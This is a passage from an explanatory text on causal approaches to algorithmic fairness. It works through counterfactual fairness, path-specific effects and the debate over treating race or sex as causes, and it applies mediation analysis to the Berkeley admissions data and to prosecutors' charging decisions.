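Let the groups be the same size, and let U have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 in each. If the insurer fits a straight line to car colour alone, the best predictor is Ŷ = 1.5X. A driver in group 1 with a car of redness 3 therefore gets a prediction of $450. To check whether this is counterfactually fair, we take three steps:

1. Infer the noise. Since 3 = 2 × 1 + U, her aggression U is 1.
2. Change the attribute. Set A to 0 and leave U at 1.
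3. Recompute the prediction. Her car would have had redness 1, so the insurer would have predicted $150.

The predictor that ignores group is unfair because it gives her three times the prediction she would have received in the other group. Her true cost is $300. If the insurer uses both colour and group, the best predictor is Ŷ = 3X − 6A, which is fair because it predicts $300 whichever group she is in.

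This is different from comparing two drivers with the same car. A driver in group 0 with a car of redness 3 must have an aggression of 3, and the fair predictor charges that driver $900. The two drivers differ in aggression as well as in group, so the difference between their prices isn't the effect of group on either driver's price.

Using A does not always solve the problem. If worse roads added $100 to the accident costs of everyone in group 1, the most accurate predictor would also add $100, so it would no longer be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues' general solution is to predict only from things that A does not affect, such as U. In the original example, such a predictor also satisfies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent more generally.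 Silva (2024) disputes this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

### Three levels of assumptions and the law school study

A real insurer could not read a driver's aggression off an equation it knew to be true. Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumptions that a modeller might make instead:

- At Level 1, the model uses only recorded features that A does not affect. The modeller needs to know which features these are, but for race or sex there may be few or none.
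- At Level 2, the modeller assumes that unobserved variables, such as a student's knowledge, partly cause the recorded features, and estimates them from the data.
- At Level 3, the modeller writes a full equation for each feature, usually a predicted value plus an error term, and uses the error term as the input to the predictor.

Higher levels extract more information from the features, but they depend on equations that even experiments on every variable could not fully confirm. Kusner and colleagues call such equations "conjectures" and advise treating the models as provisional.

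They tried the approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and the law school entrance exam score. They believed that race and sex affect both sets of grades and the exam score, so they had no inputs to use at Level 1. For Level 2, they assumed that an unobserved "knowledge" variable, independent of race and sex, also affects both sets of grades and the exam score. For Level 3, they predicted earlier grades and exam scores from race and sex, then used the differences between each student's actual and predicted results as inputs.

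| Predictor | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Grades and exam score only | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors are 5 to 6 percent larger than those of the most accurate predictor. Kusner and colleagues believe that first-year grades are biased. If they are right, this gap overstates the accuracy lost by making predictions fair, because some of the measured error is the intended correction for that bias.

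To test the two ordinary predictors for fairness, they assumed that the Level 2 model was true and used it to generate data for students with their actual race and sex, and with one of the two changed. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, though less for the one that ignored race and sex. Changing sex made little difference, because in the fitted model sex barely affected grades or exam scores. These results show how the predictors behave if the model's equations hold, but do not establish that the equations describe real law schools.

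### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Counterfactual fairness treats every influence of A as a problem, but it can miss influences that cancel out. Silva discusses an example by Plečko and Bareinboim in which one sex performs less well at work, and the employer pays that sex a bonus that exactly offsets the resulting difference in pay. Changing an employee's sex would not change the salary, even though the employer openly uses sex to set it. Silva replies that he and his co-authors designed counterfactual fairness for building predictors, not for diagnosing existing salaries, and that their original paper allowed for versions limited to certain paths.

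To separate the paths, let M be a mediator between A and the prediction, such as performance at work. Ŷ(a, M(a′)) is the prediction for someone whom the model treats as a member of group a, but whose mediator has the value it would have had in group a′. Writing E for the average, the definitions that Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, use become

```
Direct effect   = E[Ŷ(a, M(a′))] − E[Ŷ(a′, M(a′))]
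Indirect effect = E[Ŷ(a, M(a))]  − E[Ŷ(a, M(a′))]
```

The direct effect is the change in the model's prediction when group membership A changes and the mediator stays as it was. The indirect effect is the further change when the mediator then changes too. The two add up to the total effect. A *path-specific effect* extends the idea to graphs with several mediators by changing A only along chosen paths.

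Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, use a graph of college admissions to explain this. Race affects educational opportunity, which affects both how well prepared applicants are for college and how they score on an admissions test. Preparation affects the test score as well. The committee sees race and the test score. The following equations fit that graph, with invented numbers and no noise:

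```
Opportunity = 10 − 4A
Preparation = 5 × Opportunity
Test score  = Preparation + 2 × Opportunity
Admit if Test score + 10A is at least 55
```

Opportunity affects the test score directly, for example because some schools offer coaching for the test. The committee gives members of the disadvantaged group, A = 1, a bonus of 10 points. The table shows what would happen to an applicant from this group if we changed her race along different paths.

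| Paths on which race changes | Preparation | Test score | Bonus | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 42 | 10 | 52 | Reject |
| Race → decision | 30 | 42 | 0 | 42 | Reject |
| Race → opportunity → test → decision | 30 | 50 | 10 | 60 | Admit |
| Race → opportunity → preparation → test → decision | 50 | 62 | 10 | 72 | Admit |
| All | 50 | 70 | 0 | 70 | Admit |

She loses 8 points through the coaching path and 20 through the preparation path, and the bonus adds back 10. In the coaching row, her test score reflects the better opportunities while her preparation still reflects the worse ones. No single upbringing in this model would produce that combination, which is one reason such effects require strong assumptions.

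*Path-specific fairness* requires the admission rate among similar applicants to stay the same when race changes only along the paths we object to. If we object to every path and compare applicants with the same recorded features, path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness.

Chiappa and Gillam do this by correcting the features. If we object only to the coaching path, they would change this applicant's test score from 42 to 50 and leave everything else unchanged. An applicant who had scored 5 points more than the equations predict would keep those 5 points after the correction. The method in *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) instead averages over the features that unfair paths affect. Chiappa and Gillam point out that this discards the information those features contain about the individual.

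Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show in *PC-Fairness* that many of these measures differ only in which causal paths they include and which facts about a person they condition on.

| Measure | Paths | Facts about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | All | None |
| Direct discrimination | Direct path from A | None, or the group |
| Indirect discrimination | Paths through features with no legal justification | None, or the group |
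| Individual direct discrimination | Direct path from A | Group and features |
| Counterfactual fairness | All | Group and features |

According to Wu and colleagues, laying the measures out this way showed that nobody had yet studied indirect discrimination against a particular individual, probably because it is difficult to define and compute.

### Choosing the paths is a moral judgement

Two committees could agree on every number in the admissions table and still disagree about whether the applicant's rejection was unfair. The first objects only to the direct use of race. It finds nothing unfair in the rejection, since she would have been rejected even without the bonus. The second accepts the bonus as affirmative action but objects to the advantage that coaching gives. It finds the rejection unfair because she would have been admitted without her disadvantage in coaching. More data could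 make the numbers more precise but would not settle which advantages are unfair.

Whether the effect shown by an arrow is fair can also depend on facts that the graph leaves out. Kusner and colleagues accept the effect of sex on admission through choice of department if the choice was under the applicant's control. If departments had discouraged women from applying, the graph and the admission figures could be the same, but the argument from free choice would fail.

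Researchers who develop these methods mostly leave others to decide which causal paths are discriminatory. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* calls this choice a "domain specific issue", and *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) says users will probably need advice from policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) says the choice depends on ethical standards and context. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* considers causal language useful because it makes such judgements explicit. That seems right, although users can still draw a causal graph too coarse to show a disputed path.

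*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that sorting causal paths into good and bad is too permissive. Suppose a court system uses defendants' income to help decide trials, and a minority group has lower incomes because of discriminatory hiring. We can then object to the path from race to income. If the group had lower incomes for some innocent reason, that objection would disappear, but deciding trials by income could still be unfair. The paper describes an alternative that treats any causal path from a protected group to the decision as objectionable unless something outweighs the objection.

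### When a feature records both injustice and need

The hardest features to classify are those that past discrimination has shaped and that also predict who needs help. Suppose that at another school, parents and teachers have given girls less support, which has lowered each girl's score by 15 marks. A model flags every pupil with fewer than 50 marks, and these pupils will fail without a tutor. One girl has 45 marks and would have had 60 as a boy.

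| Measure | Verdict on flagging pupils by their marks |
|---|---|
| Total effect | Not zero, since the model would flag more pupils if all were girls |
| Proxy discrimination | None, unless we label marks a proxy, and then the model cannot use them |
| Unresolved discrimination | Present, unless we accept marks as a resolving variable |
| Counterfactual fairness | Violated, since the girl would have no flag as a boy |
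| Direct effect | Zero, since the model does not use sex |
| Indirect effect | The same as the total effect |
| Path-specific fairness | Depends on whether we permit the path through support and marks |

A more detailed graph does not help here. In the admissions example, a committee could reject the effect of coaching and keep the effect of preparation. At this school, the missing support is both the injustice and the reason the girl needs a tutor, so removing its influence from the flag also removes the information that she will fail.

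Coston and colleagues base their main objection to attribute counterfactuals on a case like this. They argue that the school has to give the girl a tutor to correct the earlier discrimination, and that it might not do so if it treated her as a boy. They consider the approach counterproductive for risk assessment and think similar arguments apply to child welfare screening and lending. They add that, in practice, the usual methods either exclude important features, such as a person's history, or require a complete structural causal model.

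The objection is serious because counterfactual fairness does not depend on what the prediction is for. Adding 15 marks to the girl's record would help her if she were applying for a selective course, but the same correction takes help away when the help is given for low marks. Silva gives an example where the correction helps, in which a disabled applicant to law school has the same grades as an applicant without the disability. If the disability lowers grades, the disabled applicant would have done better without it, and a sensible counterfactually fair predictor gives credit for that.

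Counterfactual fairness requires only that the girl get the same flag she would have got had she been a boy and scored 60. The school could satisfy it by flagging girls with 45 marks and boys with 60. That might be acceptable if the school has plenty of tutors, but if places are limited, she would have to compete with boys who would pass without tutoring.

A defender can reply that predicting and deciding are separate steps. Silva describes counterfactual fairness as a way of selecting what information a predictor may use, and decision-makers can then add other aims. For example, they can use ordinary predictions to filter out extreme cases, then rank the remaining candidates by fair predictions. This answers the objection that the definition forbids tutoring the girl, but it means the school also needs an ordinary prediction of who will fail.

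Another reply is to permit the path through marks when the flag leads to tutoring and forbid it when the flag leads to exclusion. This gives the right result in both cases, but the result depends mostly on a moral judgement about the flag's purpose, which the school has to make before it can apply the definition.

Silva also considers the opposite worry, that an opportunity gained through a fair prediction may harm the disadvantaged person who receives it. A business owner who faces prejudice from customers is more likely to default on a loan, and ignoring that risk could leave the owner in debt. Silva responds that institutions should share the burden of failure, for example through public funds that reduce the borrower's losses or through easy transfers between university courses. This is reasonable, but it depends on somebody providing the money or the transfers.

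The reply that best fits the tutoring case is to allocate help by a different criterion. In *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) look for the allocation that does the most good within a budget, subject to a limit on privilege. Nobody's expected outcome may exceed what it would have been had they belonged to another group by more than a set margin. They tried this on data from 345 New York high schools, with a hypothetical budget for 25 calculus teachers and the aim of getting more pupils to take college entrance exams. Without the limit, their model assigned every teacher to a mostly white school, but with a strict limit it assigned them to mostly black and mostly Hispanic schools.

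This limit would not stop the school from tutoring the girl, because even with a tutor she would do no better than she would have done as a boy. Tutoring her would also do more good than tutoring a boy who would pass anyway. But to apply the criterion, the school would have to know how much a tutor helps each pupil as well as how sex affects exam results.

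## What it means to change someone's race or sex

All these measures involve setting A to another value and computing the effects. In the insurance example, this meant changing the driver's A from 1 to 0 and recomputing her car's colour. Researchers disagree about whether such a change corresponds to anything real when A is race or sex.

### No causation without manipulation

The oldest objection comes from statistics. In 1986 Paul Holland published a motto that he and Donald Rubin had made up: "no causation without manipulation". As Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, explains, an analyst who claims a causal effect must be able to name an intervention that someone could hypothetically carry out, even if ethics or physics would prevent it. The course notes *Causes* quote a later version from Holland, that causes are "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess".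 Applied to fairness, the argument runs:

1. A causal effect compares what happens under two treatments, so it needs a treatment that someone could, at least in principle, change.
2. Nobody could change a person's race or sex and leave the rest of the person as it was.
3. The effect of race or sex on what happens to a person is therefore undefined.

Many researchers reject the first premise. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) cites Judea Pearl and others who think that something can be a cause even if we can't manipulate it. On this view, we only need to set the variable to another value in the model.

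That removes the practical difficulty, but it is still unclear what changing someone's race or sex means. The girl with 45 marks would have had 60 "as a boy", which could mean several things. If it means that someone changed the sex on her record last week, she would still have 45. If it means that her parents and teachers had always treated her as a boy, as the earlier calculation assumed, she would have 60. If it means that she had been conceived with a Y chromosome, it is unclear whether that pupil would be the same person. A structural equation always gives an answer because the modeller has already chosen one of these changes.

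The same problem affects estimates from data. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (Rahmattalabi and Xiang, 2022) connects it to the consistency assumption, which requires that a treatment has no hidden versions with different results. If "race" in the data covers several versions, the estimate is an average over them.

### When features are part of the category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have a more radical objection, which would hold even if we could manipulate anything. They think many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, so a causal graph with arrows from sex to those features is wrong.

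The objection is to *modularity*, the assumption that we can change one equation in a causal model and leave the others unchanged. To find the direct effect of sex on admission to Berkeley, for example, we override the equation for choice of department and keep the one for admission. This assumes that "sex" would mean the same thing if men and women no longer chose different departments.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to illustrate the problem. Suppose a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". By modularity, we could have every Catholic go to synagogue on Saturdays instead, and being Catholic would still have all its other effects. But going to Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. They call this relation *constitutive*, like that between a water molecule and its hydrogen atoms. A cause comes before its effect, whereas parts exist at the same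 time as the whole they make up.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex is similar. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people associate mathematics with men. Together, facts like these give sex its social meaning, and that meaning makes sex discrimination a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If we remove everything social to isolate "sex on its own", we are left with a trait about as socially significant as earlobe shape, and it becomes hard to say why its direct effect matters so much. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore want diagrams of the features that constitute a group, followed by a moral debate about which ways of acting on those features are wrong.

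The argument is strongest against sweeping hypotheticals, such as what the effect of race would be if black families had the same incomes and neighbourhoods as white families. In that world, race might well mean something else. The argument is weaker against a change to one person's file. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass and remain Catholic, and that a woman who applies to study mathematics doesn't alter what sex means in society. They reply that we study individual cases to learn about general relations. But an auditor often only wants to find out how one committee or model responds to particular applications.

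Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, calls a version of this argument an "old favorite zombie". In that version, no aspect of race can be a cause because race has many constituents and no single intervention obviously controls them all. Silva is right that this doesn't follow, because an employer can respond to one aspect, such as a name. But this doesn't answer the point about modularity, which is whether we can separate the aspects without losing their meaning.

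### The imaginary Nora

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) applies both worries to statements such as "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." To judge whether this is true, we need to know what it means to be Latina and which imaginary world to consider.

Kasirzadeh and Smart compare three views of race. Sceptics think that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change. Constructivists think that history and power created races, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that we can vary such a category for one person separately from that history and power. That perhaps leaves the view that race is a biological trait. This view would suit the mathematics, but they consider it scientifically outdated.

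The bank's decision may also depend on which imaginary world we choose. In one, Nora has the same income and address but isn't Latina. In another, her family has a different history and she earns more as a result. The bank might refuse her in the first and accept her in the second. Both worlds resemble ours in some ways, and there is no neutral standard for deciding which similarities matter most.

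Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, holds fixed only what the protected attribute does not affect, which is why the driver's car became less red when her group changed. Kasirzadeh and Smart are therefore wrong to describe it as assuming that everything about a person except the attribute stays the same. Their better question is how a modeller could know what the attribute does not affect. The law school study assumed, without evidence, that "knowledge" was independent of race and sex.

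They don't propose a ban, but they list questions for designers to answer first. These include which view of race the designers have adopted and why, whom they consulted about it, and whether the verdict would change if the counterfactual were evaluated differently.

### Changing what a decision-maker perceives

In 2011 Greiner and Rubin proposed what became the standard reply. They keep the applicant the same and change the decision-maker's perception of the applicant's race or sex. We then only have to imagine the same Nora applying to a loan officer who believes her race or sex is different.

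Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, apply this to prosecutors, who read a police report and decide whether to charge the person arrested. The imagined experiment replaces "white" with "Black" in the report, or the reverse. If A is race as the prosecutor perceives it and D = 1 is a decision to charge, the effect is

E[D(A←Black) − D(A←white) | arrested].

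Someone could actually change what an employer believes about an applicant's race, and researchers do something similar when they change the names on job applications. This belief can also explain racial discrimination, even when the employer is mistaken about the applicant's race. That helps answer an argument sketched in *Is Race a Cause?* (2022), that we cannot explain racial discrimination unless race is a cause.

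Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this reply because people do not agree on what they perceive when they perceive race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) develop the point in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* by imagining an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a stick, either with a pointed hat and warts or without them. Viewers see a witch casting a spell in the first case and a woman talking to herself in the second, rather than the same act with different hats.

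They expect the same of prosecutors. A file might state that a suspect was arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn. Giving a black and a white suspect this same location creates a new difference between their files, because a prosecutor may find the white suspect's presence there surprising and the black suspect's unremarkable. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite psychological research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was black.

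The effect is still well defined despite this argument. If we change one word in a report, prosecutors will either charge more often or they won't, whatever they associate with the word. But the argument does affect how we interpret the result, especially when it is zero. If police arrest black people more readily, three earlier arrests are weaker evidence of offending for a black suspect than for a white one, so a prosecutor who treats the two files identically may be treating the black suspect too harshly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a researcher who calls a difference discrimination, or its absence fairness, must say which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. They are right, and we cannot determine those similarities by experiment.

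### How timing decides which discrimination counts

A perception-based effect begins when somebody perceives the person, and everything earlier is background. In an invented example, 1,000 black and 1,000 white residents behave alike. Police stop 400 of the black residents and 200 of the white ones. They arrest 30 percent of the black people they stop and 20 percent of the white people. Prosecutors then charge half of those arrested, whatever their race, so 60 black residents and 20 white residents face charges.

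The table shows what would happen to the black residents if officials had perceived them as white from some point onwards.

| Perception changes before | Black residents charged | Charges due to perceived race |
|---|---|---|
| The charging decision | 60 | 0 |
| The arrest decision | 40 | 20 |
| The stop | 20 | 40 |

An auditor of the prosecutors would be correct to report no effect of race, and an auditor of the whole process would also be correct to attribute two thirds of the charges to race.

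Gaebler and colleagues use this feature deliberately. An arrest comes after the police officer's perception of race but before the prosecutor's, so researchers can study discrimination by prosecutors even if the police discriminated. Rahmattalabi and Xiang recommend including the time of the manipulation in the definition of fairness. In their example, a company's interviewers score women unfairly, and its managers then hire strictly by score. Among candidates with the same score, sex makes no difference to who is hired, so the unfairness appears only if the manipulation comes before the interview.

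Choosing a late moment still makes exchangeability more plausible, because the analyst can treat more of the recorded data as background and adjust for it. But as Rahmattalabi and Xiang acknowledge, the analyst cannot then detect earlier discrimination. They also observe that discrimination law usually concerns how a particular employer or official behaved, which suits a late starting point. A government trying to understand why so many more black residents face charges would need an early one.

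Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that we can separate the stages so neatly, because a history of unequal arrests shapes what prosecutors associate with race. That may be true of the prosecutors' thinking, but the measure still leaves out the 40 extra charges in the example, which arise before any prosecutor opens a file. Similarly, the girl with 45 marks is not treated unfairly under a measure that begins when the model receives her record, because the model uses only her marks and she had lost the other 15 long before.

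### Changing a proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on a proxy, which avoids any claim about what a decision-maker perceives. Their approach also fits a common constructivist view of race as a "bundle of sticks", which *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) traces to Sen and Wasow. An experimenter can swap one stick, such as a name or an address, even though nobody can swap the whole bundle.

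Kasirzadeh and Smart say their criticism also applies to Kilbertus and colleagues. That seems too strong, since we can change the name on a form without any theory of race. We need a theory only when we claim that the name stands for race. According to *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, whether it makes sense to model race causally depends on the situation and the moral and factual context, but this does not cast doubt on well-designed experiments that test for discrimination.

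When we change a proxy for race or sex, the result covers only that proxy. Rahmattalabi and Xiang point out that a well-known experiment with names on CVs measured only the discrimination that names trigger, and that changing postcodes would have given a different result. A lender could ignore names and still penalise people for where they live. Testing more proxies helps, but someone has to decide when the list is complete and whether to change the proxies one at a time or together.

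### Letting other traits change with race

The most developed recent defence of race as a cause, Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects an assumption that both sides had shared, namely that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. Leavitt compares one decision-maker's responses to two files, and the files may differ in other traits as well as race. If v and v′ are those other traits, the effect is

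D(Black, v) − D(white, v′).

When v and v′ are the same, this is the usual all-else-equal effect. When each follows the distribution found in its own racial group, Leavitt calls it the *all-else-within-race effect*. The two can also be combined by holding some traits fixed and letting others vary.

Suppose prosecutors charge 60 percent of people arrested in Brownsville and 40 percent of those arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side, whatever their race. Suppose too that 80 percent of black suspects and 20 percent of white suspects were arrested in Brownsville, and the rest on the Upper East Side. The all-else-equal effect is zero. For the within-race effect, we weight the two rates by each group's locations:

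```
Black suspects:  0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%
White suspects:  0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%
Effect:          12 percentage points
```

Which effect is estimated can change a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning that tested whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect showed a preference for Hispanic candidates.

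Leavitt replies to the constructivists that a white suspect in Brownsville is unusual but still white, because people assign race by actual or presumed descent. A file can therefore combine either race with any other traits and still make sense. This is a good answer to the charge that such comparisons are meaningless, and it also lets a researcher treat neighbourhood as part of race without abandoning causal inference.

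But the within-race effect does not isolate a decision-maker's response to race alone. In the example, it is 12 points even though no prosecutor treats two people from the same place differently. If cases reach prosecutors at random and location is all that matters, the effect equals the raw gap in charging rates, which is what demographic parity compares. Leavitt can fairly call the effect causal, since it describes how the same prosecutor would respond to different files. Whether the prosecutor should respond to location is still a moral question, and Leavitt agrees that researchers have to choose an effect on substantive grounds and defend their choice.

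### Asking about mechanisms instead

In *Race as a Cause*, Woodward (2026) defines causes by interventions, as Holland did, but treats the impossibility of manipulating race as a warning that a causal claim about race is probably unclear and needs rewording. For example, claims that race causes poverty rest on counterfactuals that we don't know how to assess. Woodward shares some of the constructivists' criticisms, including the one about modularity, but still wants causal analysis of the specific social and economic mechanisms that produce racial disadvantage.

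*Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes often don't hold for race. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022) sees more use in estimates of race's effects, as a starting point for discovering the mechanisms of racism, which policies can then change.

For the girl with 45 marks, Woodward's approach would replace "What if she had been a boy?" with "What if her teachers and parents had given her the support they give boys?" The second question is about a change that people could make, and a school could test part of it by giving some girls more support. It is also easier to connect to a remedy. However, this approach covers only the mechanisms that someone has identified. Counterfactual fairness requires a prediction to be free of every effect of sex, and we cannot tell from a list of known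 mechanisms whether any are missing.

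## Estimating the effect of group membership from data

Records show each person in only one group. Even when researchers agree on what changing A would mean, they have to use other people's records to estimate what would have happened to someone in the other group. They can often estimate averages this way, under assumptions that are sometimes reasonable, but they usually can't determine the outcome for a particular person.

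### Total, direct and indirect effects

In an invented example, a model flags loan applicants as likely to default. Every applicant starts with a 10 percent chance of being flagged. The model adds 5 percentage points for belonging to group 1 (A = 1), 20 for having missed a payment (M) and 10 for being born in the poorer of two regions (Z). Because of past segregation, 60 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0 were born in the poorer region. In both regions, 50 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0 have missed a payment.

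The model flags 31 percent of group 1 and 16 percent of group 0. Part of this 15-point gap comes from region of birth, which group membership does not affect. The *adjustment formula* removes that part:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ_z P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

We compare the groups within each region and then average the differences over the regions. The model flags 35 percent of group 1 and 24 percent of group 0 in the poorer region, and 25 and 14 percent in the richer one. The difference is 11 percentage points in both regions, so the total effect is 11 points.

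This is right only if, among people from the same region, group membership is unrelated to the flags they would get in either group. That is exchangeability again, applied to group membership instead of a decision, and it fails if the analyst has overlooked a confounder. Positivity matters too, since the groups can't be compared in a region that has members of only one.

To split the total effect, we need to know how often the model would flag people if it treated them as members of group a but they had the payment histories of group a′. The *mediation formula* gives this:

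P(Ŷ(a, M(a′)) = 1) = Σ_z Σ_m P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, M = m, Z = z) × P(M = m | A = a′, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The flag rates come from the records of one group and the payment histories from the records of the other. For the lender, the direct effect is 5 points. The indirect effect is 6 points, because the share of people with a missed payment is 30 points higher in group 1, and a missed payment adds 20 points to the chance of a flag.

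The mediation formula needs more assumptions than the adjustment formula. There must be no hidden common cause of the mediator and the prediction, even one unrelated to group membership. The payment history someone would have had in group 0 must also be independent of the prediction they would receive as a member of group 1 with a given history. No experiment can test this directly, because nobody can belong to one group while having the payment history they would have had in the other. If the auditor has all the model's inputs, these assumptions are easier to defend for a model than for a human decision-maker, because nothing else can affect the model's output.

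### Splitting an observed gap

An auditor usually starts with a gap in recorded outcomes between groups and wants to know what causes it. Plečko and Bareinboim's Standard Fairness Model is a template that divides the variables other than group and outcome into confounders and mediators. It requires fewer assumptions than a full causal graph because the analyst doesn't have to draw the arrows among the confounders or among the mediators.

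They then divide the gap into direct, indirect and *spurious* parts. The spurious part is the difference that would remain if group membership had no effect on anyone. For the lender, we can move from one group's flag rate to the other's in three steps.

| People | Flagged | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 as it is | 16% | |
| Group 1, had they belonged to group 0 | 20% | Spurious, 4 points |
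| The same, but with their actual payment histories | 26% | Indirect, 6 points |
| Group 1 as it is | 31% | Direct, 5 points |

In symbols, the steps are

```
Spurious = P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 1)       − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)
Indirect = P(Ŷ(0, M(1)) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 1)
Direct   = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)          − P(Ŷ(0, M(1)) = 1 | A = 1)
```

The middle terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the observed gap. If the model weighted missed payments more heavily for one group than for the other, the sizes of the direct and indirect parts would depend on the order of the steps.

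Plečko and Bareinboim connect the split to discrimination law, under which a firm can sometimes defend a practice as a business necessity. If a court accepts the use of payment histories, the lender still has to explain the other 9 points. The split also matters when there is no gap, because the parts can cancel each other out. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a model to have no gap is almost never enough to keep the causal measures small.

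### Berkeley admissions

Graduate admissions at Berkeley show how much these results depend on the assumptions. In autumn 1973 the university admitted 44.2 percent of 8,442 men and 34.6 percent of 4,321 women. Researchers mostly use a smaller dataset covering the six largest departments, where the gap is 14 percentage points.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
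|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Here sex is A, department is the mediator M and admission is the decision D. The mediation formula estimates that 555 women would have been admitted if each department had admitted women at the same rate as men. The actual number was 557, so on this calculation the direct effect of sex is practically zero, and the whole gap comes from which departments men and women applied to.

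But we can also keep the men's choices of department and admit them at the women's rates. The departments would then have admitted 1,389 men instead of 1,198, so being a woman appears to raise the admission rate by 7 percentage points. The two answers differ because 31 percent of the men but only 6 percent of the women applied to department A, where women did much better. In departments C and E, men did slightly better. An average direct effect of zero can therefore hide departments that favour opposite sexes, as *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* points out.

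Both calculations assume that department choice and admission have no hidden common cause. The statistician William Kruskal objected to this in an exchange with Peter Bickel, who had led the original study. Kruskal suggested that the state an applicant lived in might affect both. Suppose a department admits half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants. Among residents of the state it admits 80 percent of men and 60 percent of women, and among outsiders 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women. If a quarter of its male applicants and three quarters of its female applicants are residents, the overall rates are equal even though every woman's chances are 20 points lower than those of a comparable man. (The numbers are invented.)

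*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* takes up Kruskal's objection and allows any hidden common cause of department choice and admission. It still assumes that nothing hidden affects both sex and the other variables. The direct effect in a given department m is then no longer a single number. It is the difference between the admission rates if everybody applied to that department as a woman and if everybody applied to it as a man, and it lies between

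```
Lower limit = P(D = 1, M = m | women) + P(D = 0, M = m | men) − 1
Upper limit = 1 − P(D = 0, M = m | women) − P(D = 1, M = m | men)
```

For department A, this range runs from −84 to +80 points. It is so wide because 69 percent of the men and 94 percent of the women applied elsewhere, and the records don't show how department A would have treated them. For any department, the width of the range in points is the percentage of men who applied elsewhere plus the percentage of women who did.

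If the range for any department excluded zero, sex would have to affect admission directly. The reanalysis drew a million sets of probabilities that fit the data, and in every set, the range for each department included zero. It concludes that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these data.

That conclusion is right, but no pattern of admissions could have changed the result. Zero can fall outside the range only if the share of men who apply to some department and the share of women who apply to it add up to more than 100 percent. The largest sum here is 44 percent, for department C. Even if department C had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the data would have passed the test, because a hidden cause could in principle explain the pattern. With so many departments, allowing for every conceivable hidden cause is therefore too cautious to be of much use. It would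 be better to find out what the committees knew about applicants and adjust for it.

### Charging decisions after an arrest

Prosecutors are a better case for that strategy, since much of what they know about a suspect is in a file. Gaebler and colleagues estimated the effect of perceived race on charging decisions in a large American county, using felony arrests from 2013 to 2019. Their data included only people the police had arrested.

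They assume that, among arrested people with the same recorded features X, perceived race is unrelated to the decisions prosecutors would make under either perception. They call this *subset ignorability*. If it holds, the effect is the adjustment formula applied to arrested people:

Σ_x [P(D = 1 | Black, X = x, arrested) − P(D = 1 | white, X = x, arrested)] × P(X = x | arrested)

The analyst needs to know what the prosecutors relied on, but not why the police made each arrest. Gaebler and colleagues checked this with simulated data in which officers discriminated both in making arrests and in writing reports. When the analysis included everything the simulated prosecutors saw, about 95 percent of its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect. When it left out the officer's report, only 1 to 30 percent of the intervals did, and the estimates understated the discrimination.

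| Comparison | Cases | Charged | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white suspects | 25,918 | 51% and 50% | −0.8 points | −1.8 to 0.2 |
| Men and women | 34,871 | 51% and 45% | 2.5 points | 1.4 to 3.7 |

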